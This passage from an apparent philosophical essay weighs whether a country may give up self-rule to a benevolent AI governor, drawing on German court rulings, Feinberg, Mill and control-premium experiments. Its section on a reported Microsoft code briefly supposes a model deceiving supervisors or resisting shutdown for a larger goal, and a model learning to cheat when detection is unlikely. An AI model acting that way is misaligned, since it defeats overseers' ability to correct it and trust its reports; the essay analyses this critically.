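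The German constitution allows parliament to limit the right to life but not human dignity, so the court treated dignity, rather than life, as non-negotiable. According to the court, shooting down a hijacked plane to save other people would treat its passengers as mere objects. DW's *Court Scraps Law on Shooting Down Hijacked Planes* (2006) quotes the court's president, Hans-Jürgen Papier, as saying that dignity's protection "is strict and an infringement is not permissible".

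The judges considered several arguments for letting the state shoot down an aircraft with passengers on board. One was that people who board an aircraft accept that this may happen, which the judges called "an entirely preposterous fiction". Another was that the passengers would die within minutes anyway, but the judges held that a person's dignity doesn't depend on how long she has left to live.

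The most important argument was that the state also has a duty to protect the people on the ground. The court agreed and gave the state wide discretion over how to do so, but only by means that the constitution permits. The government should protect as many people as it can within this side constraint. If a plane carrying 150 passengers is about to crash into a stadium with 20,000 people in it, a government that minimised deaths would shoot it down, but the German government may not, however many people are in the stadium.

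This constraint is fairly narrow. The court thought the state could shoot down an aircraft carrying only the attackers, since they had created the danger and could end it by turning away. In that case it weighed the lives on each side and found the force proportionate. It still struck down the whole law because the federal parliament had no power to pass it. The court also left open whether citizens might have to sacrifice their lives if an attack threatened to destroy the state itself, so it never decided whether the constraint would hold whatever the consequences.

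### Constraints with a threshold

Nozick left a similar question open, saying he hoped to avoid deciding whether side constraints still hold when keeping to them would lead to catastrophe. Many philosophers who believe in constraints think that a constraint has a threshold, an amount of harm at which people may break it. If the threshold for hanging an innocent man is 1,000 lives, the police chief may not hang him to save 900 people but may do so to save 1,000.

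A threshold differs from a large weight because a weight lets people trade away, for small gains, small pieces of a value, such as a thousandth of a country's self-rule at a time. If any loss of self-rule were allowed only to save at least 10 million lives, the country could not give up even the first thousandth to save fewer.

The obvious objection is that any threshold is arbitrary. Suppose the threshold is 1,000 lives and the mob is threatening 999 people, so the chief may not hang the innocent man. If a woman then walks into the square and the mob threatens her too, he may. Her life alone could never have justified the hanging, yet her arrival changes it from a serious wrong to a permissible act. The legal philosopher Larry Alexander raised difficulties of this kind in *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000).

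A defender of thresholds can reply that many ordinary distinctions have vague borders. No exact number of grains makes a heap, but five grains are not a heap and a million are. Perhaps five lives are likewise too few to justify the hanging and a million are enough, with no exact number at which this changes. This is a good reply to the claim that thresholds don't exist, but an official or an optimiser still needs a number to apply. An arbitrary number is acceptable for a speed limit, because a limit of 50 works about as well as one of 55. It would be much harder to justify one to a man who must hang because parliament chose 1,000 rather than 1,100.

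### Values that cannot be compared

Calling a value non-negotiable can also mean that it cannot be measured against other values. In *The Morality of Freedom*, Raz calls two options incommensurable if neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. One of his examples is a person who could succeed as a lawyer or a clarinettist. If the two careers were equally good, a slightly higher salary in law would make law the better choice. But the extra salary may well not settle the choice, and in that case the careers were not equally good. A ranking of such options is incomplete because it leaves some pairs unordered, whereas a weighted score or a lexical ranking orders every pair.

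Incommensurability does not rank one value above another. If friendship had lexical priority over money, it would be worth more than any sum. If the two are incommensurable, friendship is not worth more than a million pounds, and it isn't worth less. So the claim that self-rule and longer lives are incommensurable gives a country no reason either to refuse the AI governor or to accept it.

Raz thinks that refusing to put a price on friendship is part of being a friend. If a man wonders how much money he would want for dropping a friend, and concludes that £80,000 would be about right, he has shown that he is not much of a friend, rather than discovered what the friendship is worth. This differs from Kant's claim that people have no price, because friends partly create the relationship by refusing to trade it.

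People who refuse in this way can still accept a good deal of loss. A woman who takes a better-paid job 300 miles away does not betray her friends, even though she will see them less and they may be sad about it. She would betray them if she took the same amount of money to stop seeing them. Friends must not sell their friendship, but they need not turn down everything that would reduce their time together.

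### Satisfying preferences

An optimiser that faces incommensurable options can discard any option clearly worse than another, but it then has no basis for choosing among the rest. Tasioulas (2022) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* that incommensurability therefore casts doubt on whether a function that finds the single best option always exists.

Tasioulas gives the example of bail. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein treat bail decisions essentially as predictions of whether the accused will run away or reoffend. If so, judges who disagree about similar cases must be making errors, and an algorithm could reduce them. Tasioulas replies that judges should also consider how serious the charge is and what detention would do to the accused person's dependants. There may be no single best way to balance these considerations, so some of the variation between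 judges may be reasonable. He thinks such incommensurability can be a good reason to leave decisions to people, who develop their tastes and characters by making them, but he accepts that this has to be balanced against treating like cases alike.

Tasioulas's broader objection is to the idea that an AI should satisfy as many human preferences as possible, which he finds in *Human Compatible* (2019) by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. He asks why, on that view, the Romans should not have fed a few Christians to the lions. Even if each of ten Christians' wish to live counts 1,000 times as much as a spectator's wish to watch, 50,000 spectators outweigh them by five to one. He adds that people's preferences may be racist, badly informed or adapted to oppression, so in ethics we have to ask what we *should* prefer.

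Some defenders of this approach would leave cruel preferences out of the sum, as the economist John Harsanyi proposed. That would save the Christians, but not the man in an example from T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He is trapped in a television transmitter and getting painful electric shocks, and his rescuers would have to interrupt a World Cup match to free him. The viewers' wish to see the football isn't cruel, so it would still count, and with enough viewers their preferences would outweigh his.

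A side constraint would protect both the Christians and the trapped man, so Tasioulas's examples count only against an optimiser that does nothing but add up preferences. But the constraint can't itself depend on people's preferences. If the AI protected the Christians only because most Romans wanted it to, the protection would end when the Romans changed their minds.

### Small risks

Absolute values are hard to apply when people don't know what will happen. Suppose a national medical database is certain to save 1,000 people but carries a one-in-a-million chance that a future dictator will use it to end elections permanently. If any loss of self-rule outranks any number of lives, it seems the country must do without the database. Almost every policy carries some risk of this kind, since even a motorway might help a rebel army reach the capital. The country would have to choose whichever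 policy carried the least risk to self-rule, and lives would matter only when two policies were equally risky.

Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raise a problem for theories that never allow certain kinds of action, such as intentionally killing an innocent person. In their example, a skier is about to start an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save them is to shoot him. If he is doing it on purpose, he is an attacker and the theory lets us shoot. If he doesn't know what he is about to cause, he is innocent and the theory forbids it. But we can't be certain which he is. If any chance of innocence were enough to protect him, we would have to let the ten people die even if he had announced his plan over the radio.

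A rule that lets us ignore small enough chances is a natural reply, but it can allow each of two acts while forbidding us to do both. Suppose we may shoot a skier as long as the chance that the skier is innocent is below 5%, and two skiers on separate slopes each have a 4% chance of being innocent. We may shoot either one, but not both, because the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.96 × 0.96, or nearly 8%.

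One could reasonably answer that the constraint protects each skier separately. The first has no complaint about the risk to the second, so if each shot is permissible, both are. This answer doesn't work for self-rule, because all the risks fall on the same people and institutions. Suppose a country ignores any risk to self-rule below one in 1,000. It passes 50 laws a year, and each has an independent one-in-2,000 chance of ending self-rule. After 40 years and 2,000 laws, the chance that self-rule has ended is about 63%, even though the risk from each law was below the country's threshold.

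The country could instead limit the total risk, for instance to 1% per century. But about 20 of these laws would reach that limit, and parliament would then have to reject the medical database because earlier parliaments had approved motorways. The 1% and the century are also as arbitrary as the number of lives that would justify hanging an innocent man.

Even the Federal Constitutional Court would let the state shoot down an aircraft if officials could reliably establish that only attackers were on board. That standard is demanding but doesn't require certainty, so it seems to allow a slight risk of killing a passenger nobody knew about.

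A very large weight deals with risk much better. If self-rule is worth 100 million lives, a one-in-a-million chance of losing it counts as a loss of 100 lives, so the country should build the database and save 1,000. Yet at this weight, the country's 10 million people could never justify giving up all their self-rule, even if they would all die otherwise. The drawback is that people have to admit that saving some number of lives would justify giving up self-rule, which many of them want to deny when they call a value non-negotiable.

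### Microsoft's draft code

AI companies must also choose which of these structures to build into their systems. On 14 September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its AI models that ranks accepting human control above finishing a task. According to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026), a model must never resist correction or shutdown, and must count any breach of the code as a failure. Gibson (2026), in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, reports that users and the businesses that deploy the models cannot override the code's red lines, which also forbid deceiving people to escape oversight.

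*Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the company's single overriding objective is for humans to keep meaningful control over AI. It matters whether the models treat this as a goal or as a constraint. A model that had human control as its goal might deceive its supervisors, or resist being shut down, to stop five other AI systems from escaping. This would be Nozick's utilitarianism of rights applied to machines. The red lines rule out such conduct, so they work as side constraints. The draft also requires any other AI system to which a model delegates work to keep to limits at least as strict. Otherwise a model could obey its own constraints and have another system break them.

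Training a model to follow a constraint may be harder than writing one down. Developers often train models by scoring what they do. Suppose a model gets 1 point for finishing a task and 0 for failing or breaching the code. A model that can't finish the task honestly loses nothing by cheating, and gains a point if nobody notices. The developers could take away 100 points for each breach they detect, but cheating would still raise the model's expected score if the chance of detection was below about 1%. The model would have learned to give the code a large weight rather than to treat it as a constraint.

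Microsoft's reasons for the code are largely about results. The company points to recent hacking campaigns by AI agents and says that the stakes are high and rising. A firm rule makes sense when nobody can trust a model to judge the exceptions, just as a recovering alcoholic may do better with a rule against drinking than by deciding about each glass. Someone could support the code for this reason without thinking that human control is worth any number of lives. The same reason would not apply to the governor in the test case, which judges well.

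The red lines are also non-negotiable only for some people, because Microsoft can change them even though users cannot. Microsoft released the draft for six weeks of public comment before using it to train any model, and planned to revise it before it guides development from 2027.

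## Whether self-rule may be given up for material benefit

A people might be entitled to give up self-rule even though nobody else may take it from them, just as Microsoft may give away its code though nobody else may take it. They could, for instance, hand over power to an AI governor that offers longer lives and higher incomes. Some philosophers deny that a people may give up self-rule, because they think no benefit could make up for the loss.

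### The argument that nothing could compensate

Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, imagines an AI that acts in humanity's best interests and decides so much better than people do that it in effect puts everyone under a guardian. He assumes that losing autonomy is a harm for which no reward can adequately compensate. Jean-Jacques Rousseau took a similar view in *Slavery*, a chapter of *The Social Contract* (1762), where he wrote that for someone who renounces everything "no indemnity is possible". An argument for this view runs as follows:

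1. People's autonomy is the standing from which they judge what counts as a benefit to them.
2. Giving up autonomy removes that standing.
3. So no benefit can compensate them for giving it up.

Krook supports his assumption with the example of the "happy slave". Before the American Civil War, defenders of slavery claimed that slaves were content, and that food and shelter made up for their lost freedom. Krook replies that nobody in captivity can be truly happy, and quotes Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery and wrote that slaves sing most when they are most unhappy. Douglass's remark is good evidence that slaves were not content. But it doesn't show whether real happiness could compensate someone for lost autonomy, because the slaves he described were unhappy.

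Rousseau's more specific reason was that everything a slave has belongs to his master, so the master can take back any payment as soon as he has made it. A citizen under the AI governor keeps her higher pay and her extra years, so this reason does not apply to her.

The numbered argument also uses "autonomy" in two senses. Feinberg (1983), in *Autonomy, Sovereignty, and Privacy*, notes that it can mean, among other things, a capacity to govern oneself or a right to do so. People need the capacity to judge what benefits them. But the citizens would be giving the governor a right to make public decisions, and a person who gives up a right to decide can usually still judge how things are going. A prisoner, for example, has lost many of his rights but still knows that a warm cell is better than a cold one.

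People give up some control to doctors, employers and traffic law without losing this capacity. A patient under general anaesthetic can't decide anything during the operation, but she can decide afterwards whether it was worth it. A defender of the argument can answer that these losses are partial or temporary, whereas someone who gave up autonomy completely and permanently could never judge the exchange afterwards. But she could still judge it beforehand. A father who runs into a burning house to save his daughter knows that he may die, and he can still be right that saving her is worth it.

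Early deaths are a bigger difficulty. Someone who dies has no autonomy left in any sense, and 20,000 more people a year would die early if the country refused the governor. If the standing to judge is worth more than any benefit, that seems a reason to protect it in as many people as possible, which the governor would do. A defender could reply, as in the case of dignity, that autonomy sets a limit on what people may do and is not a good to preserve wherever they can. He would then have to explain why surrendering some of it is worse than letting other people lose all of theirs.

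A narrower version of the argument does apply to the governor. Citizens who accept the governor today can see that longer lives and higher pay are benefits by their own standards. In forty years their grandchildren may care more about quiet villages than about income. If the governor also decides which public aims to pursue, the grandchildren will have no way to insist that it provide benefits they want.

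### A good to trade or a right to decide

Feinberg distinguishes freedom, which is a good, from sovereignty, which is a right. A person's freedom depends on how many options are open to her and how many further options those lead to. She may sensibly trade some of it for money, safety or a quiet life. Sovereignty is her right to decide on such trades within her own domain, and nobody may override it even to give her more freedom. Dragging a man against his will from a police state into a liberal democracy gives him more options but violates his sovereignty.

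Feinberg holds that freedom comes in degrees but sovereignty is all or nothing. A foreign fishing boat in a country's waters violates its sovereignty just as a squadron of fighter jets over its capital does, though the jets are more serious. A government therefore can't defend a seat-belt law by saying that the law intrudes only a little on people's sovereignty. Feinberg thinks that liberals who want to allow such laws should draw the boundary of personal sovereignty so that it protects only critical decisions, such as whom to marry or what career to enter.

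Archard (2014) thinks that even a very small intrusion, such as swabbing a person's mouth without her consent, is wrong because it trespasses on her body. He doesn't think it violates her autonomy, which in his view merits respect only in critical life choices. A people could similarly separate critical decisions from minor ones, letting the governor choose the days for collecting rubbish while keeping control of war, taxes and citizenship. Without this distinction, a governor that imposed collection days on an unwilling people would violate their sovereignty as surely as one that took them to war.

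Even so strict a right to self-rule protects a people's choice to hand power to an AI. Feinberg, writing during the Cold War, imagines that the Canadian Parliament votes unanimously to join the United States as the fifty-first state, but Soviet threats and a Commonwealth boycott prevent it. He thinks Canada could rightly complain that other countries had violated its sovereignty, even though they had preserved its independence. By the same reasoning, outsiders who stopped a people from accepting the AI governor would violate that people's right to self-rule, even if they meant to defend it.

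Feinberg admits that a country differs from a person because its parts are people, who have rights of their own, while a person's organs and desires have none. A Canadian who opposed the union would therefore have a complaint of his own, even if every member of Parliament had voted for it.

### Contracts of slavery

Mill thinks that even a single person's power to give up liberty has a limit. In *On Liberty* (Mill, 1859), he argues that society may restrict an adult's liberty only to protect other people, but he approves of courts refusing to enforce a contract by which someone sells himself as a slave. In his view, the principle of freedom cannot require that someone "should be free not to be free". He thinks we should normally respect a person's choice because it is evidence that what he chooses is good for him, or at least bearable. A slave has to stay whether or not slavery suits him,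 so his staying is not evidence that it does. Someone who sells himself also gives up all later use of his liberty, which defeats the purpose of letting him dispose of his own life.

Feinberg objects that this protects the seller from himself, which Mill says society must not do. He imagines a sane and generous man who agrees to become a slave if the buyer first pays ten million dollars to medical research. This is a terrible risk, but Feinberg doubts it is any stranger than risking one's life to climb mountains. If each person is sovereign over himself, as Mill says elsewhere, the choice belongs to the man. Nozick also believes a free system would let people sell themselves into slavery.

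Courts can refuse to enforce the contract for other reasons. Enforcing it would mean hunting the man down if he ran away, bringing him back in irons, and prosecuting anyone who hid him. Refusing to enforce it also takes very little from him, since he can go on serving the buyer for as long as he likes. Similarly, citizens might obey the AI governor for as long as they choose, while police and courts refuse to keep it in power once the people decide to dismiss it.

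Feinberg's defence covers only choices that are voluntary enough. Arneson's *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* explains that he lets the state prevent self-harm when the choice is less than substantially voluntary. Ellerman's *Inalienable Rights* notes that in the decade before the Civil War, six American states had laws that let free Black people become slaves "voluntarily". A person's agreement to such a contract is little proof that she chose freely if the law has left her few other ways to live safely. A country that accepted the governor during a famine might likewise be agreeing to anything that would end it.

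Ellerman thinks the slavery contract is invalid even with perfect consent, because nobody can transfer responsibility for their own actions. If an employer and his servant rob a bank together, the court holds both responsible, and the servant can't plead that he was only a tool. Feinberg agrees that a slave who obeyed an order to murder would also be responsible. The police in the test case therefore remain responsible for what they do on the governor's orders, however wise the governor is.

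Ellerman's argument that agency cannot be transferred does not show that a people cannot give up the right to make laws. He accepts that it would also invalidate ordinary employment, since a worker cannot transfer her agency for eight hours any more than for life. Most people see a large moral difference between a slave and an employee who can resign. If the argument cannot explain that difference, we probably can't use it to decide which ways of handing over power are acceptable.

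### The mast and the Sirens

Some people who give up future freedom seem wise rather than servile. In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew plug their ears, tie him to the mast, and ignore any order to release him until the ship is out of danger. When he hears the singing, he demands that they untie him. Feinberg thinks they are right to refuse, because Odysseus was thinking clearly when he gave the first order and is now under a spell.

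A people can bind itself in the same way. Many countries let an independent central bank set interest rates because governments are tempted to cut them before an election. A country that panicked in its last epidemic might decide in advance that the AI governor should manage the next one. Both arrangements protect a decision made calmly from one that might be made in a hurry. The people also get their power back, as Odysseus does after passing the Sirens, unlike someone who sells himself into slavery for life.

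This reasoning does not justify a permanent governor. Citizens who want to govern themselves again after twenty years of careful thought are not under a spell. Feinberg discusses a harder example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a young Russian socialist expects to inherit large estates and signs a document that will give the land to the peasants. Only his wife can release him from it, and he makes her promise never to do so, even if he begs her. He later becomes more conservative and begs her to release him. Feinberg says she is still bound by her promise because her husband is the same person who asked for it, although she might break it out of pity if he would otherwise be permanently miserable. The case for binding a people is weaker, because after enough time the citizens who are bound are no longer the ones who made the promise.

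### Bread and freedom

Fyodor Dostoevsky's novel *The Brothers Karamazov* (1880) contains a well-known argument that people do not want freedom. Ivan Karamazov tells his brother a story in which Christ returns to earth in Seville during the Inquisition, and the Grand Inquisitor, an old cardinal, arrests him. The Inquisitor reproaches Christ for refusing to turn stones into bread when the devil tempted him in the desert. He says hungry people will always surrender their freedom to whoever feeds them, and will be grateful, because having to choose between good and evil torments them.

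This prediction may be right, and it would help explain why people might vote for the AI governor. But people's willingness to accept the trade does not mean that they may rightly accept it, or that others may rightly offer it. In the same way, a starving man will sign almost anything to get food, but his signature does not make the terms fair.

The test case lacks the worst features of the Inquisitor's plan. The Inquisitor admits that his Church must deceive people by claiming to rule in Christ's name, whereas the governor does not lie. The Inquisitor also relies on hunger, but the country in the test case is already tolerably well off. Its citizens could therefore accept the governor freely, as the Inquisitor's hungry crowds could not accept him.

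He also has a better argument than his contempt for ordinary people suggests. He says that the freedom Christ offers suits a few strong people, and asks what will become of the millions who are too weak for it. A healthy and prosperous citizen who votes against the governor similarly turns down its benefits on behalf of people who need them more than she does. She may be right to prefer freedom to those benefits for herself, but that does not settle whether she may make the same choice for a neighbour with cancer.

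### What each ranking recommends

Treating self-rule as a large weight, a lexical ranking, a side constraint or a threshold leads to different decisions in the test case. For the weight, suppose the citizens value a year of complete self-rule as much as saving 40,000 lives. The governor saves 20,000, so on lives alone they should refuse the governor. But a weighted score also counts money. If the country has 4 million households and each gains 12,000 a year, the total gain is 48 billion. If the country normally spends up to 2 million to prevent one death, that money counts for as much as another 24,000 lives. The governor's benefits then equal 44,000 lives, with more than half of that total coming from money, so the citizens should accept the governor.

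If self-rule has lexical priority, the citizens should refuse the governor whatever it offers. Under a side constraint against imposing a ruler on an unwilling people, nobody else may install the governor against the citizens' will, but whether they should accept it themselves remains open. If the constraint gives way only at a threshold of 100,000 lives saved a year, saving 20,000 is not enough to justify imposing the governor. The extra income probably doesn't count towards the threshold at all, because thresholds are meant for catastrophes, and a household that misses a rise from 40,000 to 52,000 has not suffered one.

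The table shows what happens if the number of lives changes while the gain in income stays the same.

| Structure | 200 lives a year | 20,000 lives a year | 2 million lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of 40,000 lives | Refuse | Accept | Accept |
| Lexical priority | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse, unless self-rule would collapse anyway |
| Side constraint | Nobody may impose it | Nobody may impose it | Nobody may impose it |
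| Threshold of 100,000 lives | Nobody may impose it | Nobody may impose it | Others may impose it |

In a country of ten million people, saving 200 lives a year lowers each person's annual risk of death by one in 50,000. Sweden, which has a similar population, has slightly more than 200 road deaths a year and has not banned cars. A people that chose self-rule over a benefit of this size would be making an ordinary kind of choice.

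A country of 10 million can't lose 2 million people a year for long, so the largest number must be the toll of a single disaster, such as an epidemic that only the governor could stop. Refusing its help then seems monstrous, and a lexical ranking that requires refusal looks much less plausible. Its defenders could say that a country that lost a fifth of its people might lose its political institutions too, so it should accept the governor to save self-rule. This would give the right answer for a strange reason, since the main objection to letting 2 million people die is the deaths themselves, not the threat to political institutions. Even then, the emergency would justify the governor's rule only until the epidemic was over.

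The original figure is the hardest to judge. If everyone faced the same risk, refusing the governor would add one in 500 to each person's chance of dying in a given year, or about 9.5% over fifty years. Some people would accept that risk to live in a self-governing country, as people have accepted greater risks to win independence. Others would think it mad. Sparrow would accept an AI master only for spectacular benefits, but he does not say how many lives it would have to save.

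Thresholds have a further problem here because the benefits continue. At 20,000 lives a year, the governor saves 100,000 people in five years, so a threshold of 100,000 lives in total would soon permit someone to impose the governor on the country. But the people would also be without self-rule for those five years and all the years after. It seems fairer to compare the lives saved in a year with the self-rule lost in that year, as long as the people can remove the governor at the end of any year. If they can't, they have to weigh all the lives the governor will ever save against all the self-rule the country will ever lose.

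### Who may agree to it

Suppose 6 million citizens vote to accept the governor and 4 million vote against. Majorities impose laws on minorities all the time, and the losers usually put up with this partly because they may win next time. If the governor can't be removed, they lose that chance. The majority would be taking away everyone's vote, including its own.

Requiring everyone to agree would protect the minority, but it would let one person in 10 million prevent the governor from saving 20,000 people a year. Keeping parliament also imposes a government without consent, since nobody asked the people who would die whether they agreed to it. Requiring a two-thirds majority might be a sensible compromise, though it would still leave millions of people under a ruler they had rejected.

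German law limits what a parliament may give away more strictly than Feinberg does in his Canadian example. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 30 June 2009* concerned the Treaty of Lisbon, which gave the European Union further powers. The court said it reviews whether such transfers respect the "inviolable core" of the constitution. Voters could bring the case themselves because the court held that the right to vote includes a right to democratic self-determination. The court approved the treaty, but said that only the people, and not parliament, could dissolve Germany into a European federal state, by adopting a new constitution. By analogy, the citizens in the test case would need to decide on the governor directly rather than through parliament.

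Later generations can't take part in a vote held now. If people live to about 80 and the population is stable, about a quarter of those alive forty years after a vote on the governor will have been old enough to take part in it. If 60% of them voted for the governor, about one person in six will be living under a ruler they chose.

Rousseau argued that even if a man could give away his own liberty, he could not give away his children's. Until they are old enough to decide, a father may set conditions for their safety and well-being, but he may not hand them over irrevocably. Each generation would therefore need the chance to accept or reject the ruler.

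Parents who keep self-rule leave their children free to vote for an AI governor when they grow up, whereas children born under an irremovable governor can't vote to end its rule. This difference remains even though neither group chose the constitution it was born under. But some children in a self-governing country will die early because of that system, and some of them won't live long enough to vote.

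### Lending power instead of giving it away

If the objection to handing over power is that it is permanent, the people could hand it over on terms that let them take it back. Medieval lawyers already drew this distinction when they argued about whether the Roman people had given their power to the emperor permanently or had only granted him the use of it. Ellerman (2024), in *The Historical and Modern Arguments Against Contractual Slavery*, reviews arguments that both slavery and undemocratic government are acceptable if people consent to them. In *Inalienable Rights*, Ellerman argues that the important question has always been what people consent to. A ruler with delegated power remains answerable to the people, unlike one to whom they have given it away.

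Feinberg's account of sovereignty supports this. A state that grants home rule to a region keeps its own authority because it can withdraw the grant. If citizens can dismiss the AI governor, they are in the position of the state and the governor is in that of the region. If they can't dismiss it, and it merely lets them run their local schools, the positions are reversed.

A revocable delegation of power to an AI would answer many of the objections to AI rule, because the people would control the AI's power and later generations could end the arrangement. But the people would still give up the activity of governing, which some value for its own sake. They would decide only whether to keep the AI, perhaps once every five years, and would have no say over any particular law.

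Adelstein also wants an early handover to be reversible if possible, through a legal process. But a delegation needs more than a legal process to be revocable. Somebody other than the governor has to run the vote and count it, and police and officials have to know in advance whose orders they will follow afterwards. The country needs human institutions that can take over, with records that people can read. Its citizens also need to be able to tell when to revoke the delegation, which is difficult if they rely on the governor for information about its own performance.

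Institutions can remain in place while the people in them forget how to govern. Krook predicts that as AI makes better decisions, people will think it irrational to decide for themselves, and will gradually lose the ability to make decisions and think critically. Suppose 1,000 officials know how to draw up a national budget when an AI governor takes over, and 25 of them retire each year. If the country trains nobody to replace them, half will be gone after twenty years and all of them after forty. No official will then know how to take over the budget from the governor, even though nobody voted to make it permanent and citizens can still legally dismiss it.

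Having officials review the governor's budgets would slow this loss but might not prevent it. Approving a finished plan does not teach someone to make one, and people learn to judge difficult work largely by doing it. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France airliner over the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched off. The aircraft could still fly, but the pilots had no training in flying it by hand at high altitude. They stalled it and did not recover, and all 228 people on board died in the crash.

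The country could keep its skills by letting humans govern part of the time, or part of the country. If an elected government took over for one year in ten, and did as well as elected governments used to, about 20,000 more people would die in that year, an average of 2,000 a year over the decade. If one region with 5% of the population governed itself permanently, about 1,000 more people would die there each year, and its residents could fairly ask why those deaths should fall on them. Officials could instead practise on imaginary budgets without causing any deaths, but they might not try very hard if nothing depended on the result.

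A country that wants the power to dismiss its governor must therefore accept additional deaths every year, even if it never uses that power. The better the governor performs, the more wasteful this will look. To save money, a finance minister could easily close the training college one year and cancel the elected government's turn the next, and each decision would seem sensible. A people that keeps a governor because nobody knows how to do without it is in a different position from one that keeps it because it is good, even if both vote the same way. It is therefore too simple to say, as some people would, that the country had chosen to depend on the governor.

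### Taking power back from a good ruler

Suppose the citizens have kept their skills and the AI governor is doing as well as ever, but most of them want to govern themselves again. Ending its rule would lead to about as many extra deaths each year as refusing it at the outset would have. Ending it may still be harder to justify, because that would be like ordering a lifeguard out of the water during a rescue, while refusing it would have been like never hiring one.

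However, a lifeguard does not give binding orders to everyone in the town. The citizens object to obeying the governor, not to its saving people, so they could keep it as an adviser, which might still prevent many of the deaths. They would also owe it to the people who depend on the governor to take power back slowly, perhaps starting with schools and planning and leaving hospitals until last.

The citizens who wanted to keep the governor would have a serious complaint. Suppose 6 million people vote to dismiss it and 4 million vote to keep it. If the deaths fall evenly, about 8,000 of the 20,000 people who die early each year will have voted to keep it. They could say that other people are dying so that the majority can have self-rule. The majority could answer that otherwise it would have to live under a ruler it rejects. But unlike the people who die, those who lose a vote can try again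 at the next one. The country could therefore require 60% of voters to agree before it dismissed the governor, although just over 40% could then keep everyone else under its rule.

People have a stronger claim to take power back from an AI governor that was imposed on them, because they never gave up their right to govern themselves. But patients whose treatment depends on the governor are just as vulnerable as they would be if everyone had voted for it, so this claim does not entitle anyone to switch it off overnight.

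The people could surely dismiss the governor if doing so would lead to 200 more deaths a year. If the governor were holding back an epidemic that would kill 2 million people, they should wait until the danger had passed. At 20,000 lives a year, it seems defensible to return to self-rule gradually and keep the governor's advice. An abrupt return that led to thousands more deaths to end the governor's rule a few years sooner would be much harder to defend.

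## What people choose when keeping control costs something

Nobody has run the test case as an experiment, but economists have offered people money to give up smaller kinds of control. These experiments can show whether people value control for its own sake and roughly how much they will pay for it, but not whether they are right to. Self-rule might be worth having even if nobody would pay for it, and citizens might all be mistaken if each would give half her income to keep her vote. But the claim that people everywhere regard self-rule as priceless is about what people think, so experiments can test it.

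### Paying to decide

It is hard to measure how much people value control for its own sake, because control often brings better results too. A woman who won't let her brother-in-law invest her savings may like making her own decisions, or she may think he will lose the money.

The economists Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz separated these motives in an experiment with students in Zurich, published in 2014. The students played in pairs, in which one player, the principal, started with the right to run a project and could hand that right to the other, the agent. Whoever ran the project chose between two versions of it and decided how much effort to put in. Each unit of effort raised the chance of success by one percentage point but took points away from the player who made it.

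In one round, success earned the principal 220 points under her preferred version of the project and 190 under the agent's. Failure earned her 100 either way. If she ran the project herself, her best choice was an effort of 60, which gave her a 60% chance of success but deducted 36 points. Her average earnings were then 172 points before the deduction and 136 after it. If the agent ran it with an effort of 40, she had a 40% chance of success and no deduction, so her average was also 136.

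The principal had to name the lowest effort at which she would let the agent take over, without knowing his actual effort. If she cared only about her average earnings, she would say 40. Suppose she said 60. At that effort, handing over would bring her 190 points if the project succeeded and 100 if it failed. Keeping control would bring her 184 or 64, with the same chance of success. She would then be treating an average of 136 points with control as no worse than 154 without it.

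The principal might have named 60 for another reason, such as wanting the agent to earn less. So the principals later valued the same gambles, including what the other player would get, when there was no project to control. If a principal now valued the gamble from handing over control more highly than the one from keeping it, she must have been giving something up to stay in charge. On average, principals were only just willing to hand over control when the gamble they would get by doing so was worth about 17% more to them than the one they would get by keeping it.

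Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012), in *The Control Premium*, used a simpler choice with 108 participants, mostly students at the University of Delaware. A participant could bet $20 on answering a quiz question correctly herself or on a partner answering a different one. Most participants had already estimated both chances, so the researchers could separate a liking for control from overconfidence. By their own estimates, these participants should have bet on themselves 56.3% of the time, but they did so 59.9% of the time. The average participant gave up between $0.62 and $1.19, or 8% to 15% of her expected earnings. The published 2014 version reports a wider gap, 64.9% against 56.4%, but the same range for the control premium.

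People varied widely around these averages. By the researchers' stricter count, 45 of the 69 participants with consistent choices paid nothing for control, 18 paid to have it and 6 paid to avoid it.

Freundt, Herz and Kopp, in *Choosing (not) to choose* (2026), found a similar split among 1,422 people online. They first identified two gambles that each participant considered equally good, then measured how much the participant would pay to pick one instead of letting somebody else pick. Although they had nothing to gain by picking, participants paid an average of 5% of what the gambles were worth. About 54% paid to choose and 27% paid not to. In a version where a coin toss replaced the other person, the average payment fell by half.

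This result concerns a coin rather than an AI governor, but it fits Kolodny's view that people object mainly to being beneath another person. *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020), however, reports experiments in France and Japan in which people again valued control for its own sake, but the only significant motive was a wish to rely on themselves. Neither a desire for independence from others nor a desire for power had a significant effect. This suggests that people want to do things for themselves, like the woman who sings in the choir, more than they fear having a master.

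In the test case, a household that refuses the governor forgoes 12,000 of a possible 52,000 a year, or 23%. That share is larger than any of these average premiums, and it doesn't include the deaths. The comparison doesn't show that people would accept the governor, because these participants were playing for small sums and nobody asked them to give up control for good. They were also paying for real control, whereas one voter in 10 million has almost none.

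### Paying for a vote

An experiment on taxes comes closer to politics. In *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a discussion paper from a Max Planck institute, Engel (2026) describes it as a test of two sources of legitimacy. A government has input legitimacy if its power comes from the people, and output legitimacy if it solves their problems.

Participants earned money by doing a tedious task and were supposed to pay 30% of it in tax, which went to organisations on a list of ten. By default, a random draw picked the recipient. Participants could pay to replace the draw with a vote, and the voting rules varied in how much influence they gave each voter. When participants had more influence, they were willing to pay more for the vote and paid their tax more honestly.

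This may be weaker support for self-rule than it looks. The researchers also asked participants which organisations they expected to be popular, and most believed, correctly, that other people would choose recipients they themselves found acceptable. The researchers concluded that people were buying influence mainly to send the money where they wanted it to go. If so, they might pay very little for a vote when a good result was certain without one.

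The experiment did not test that, because the alternative to voting was a random draw, not a ruler who chose well. The rest of Engel's paper discusses how AI could make government more or less legitimate, but the experiment did not involve an AI, so it gives no evidence about how citizens would react to an AI that made the decisions.

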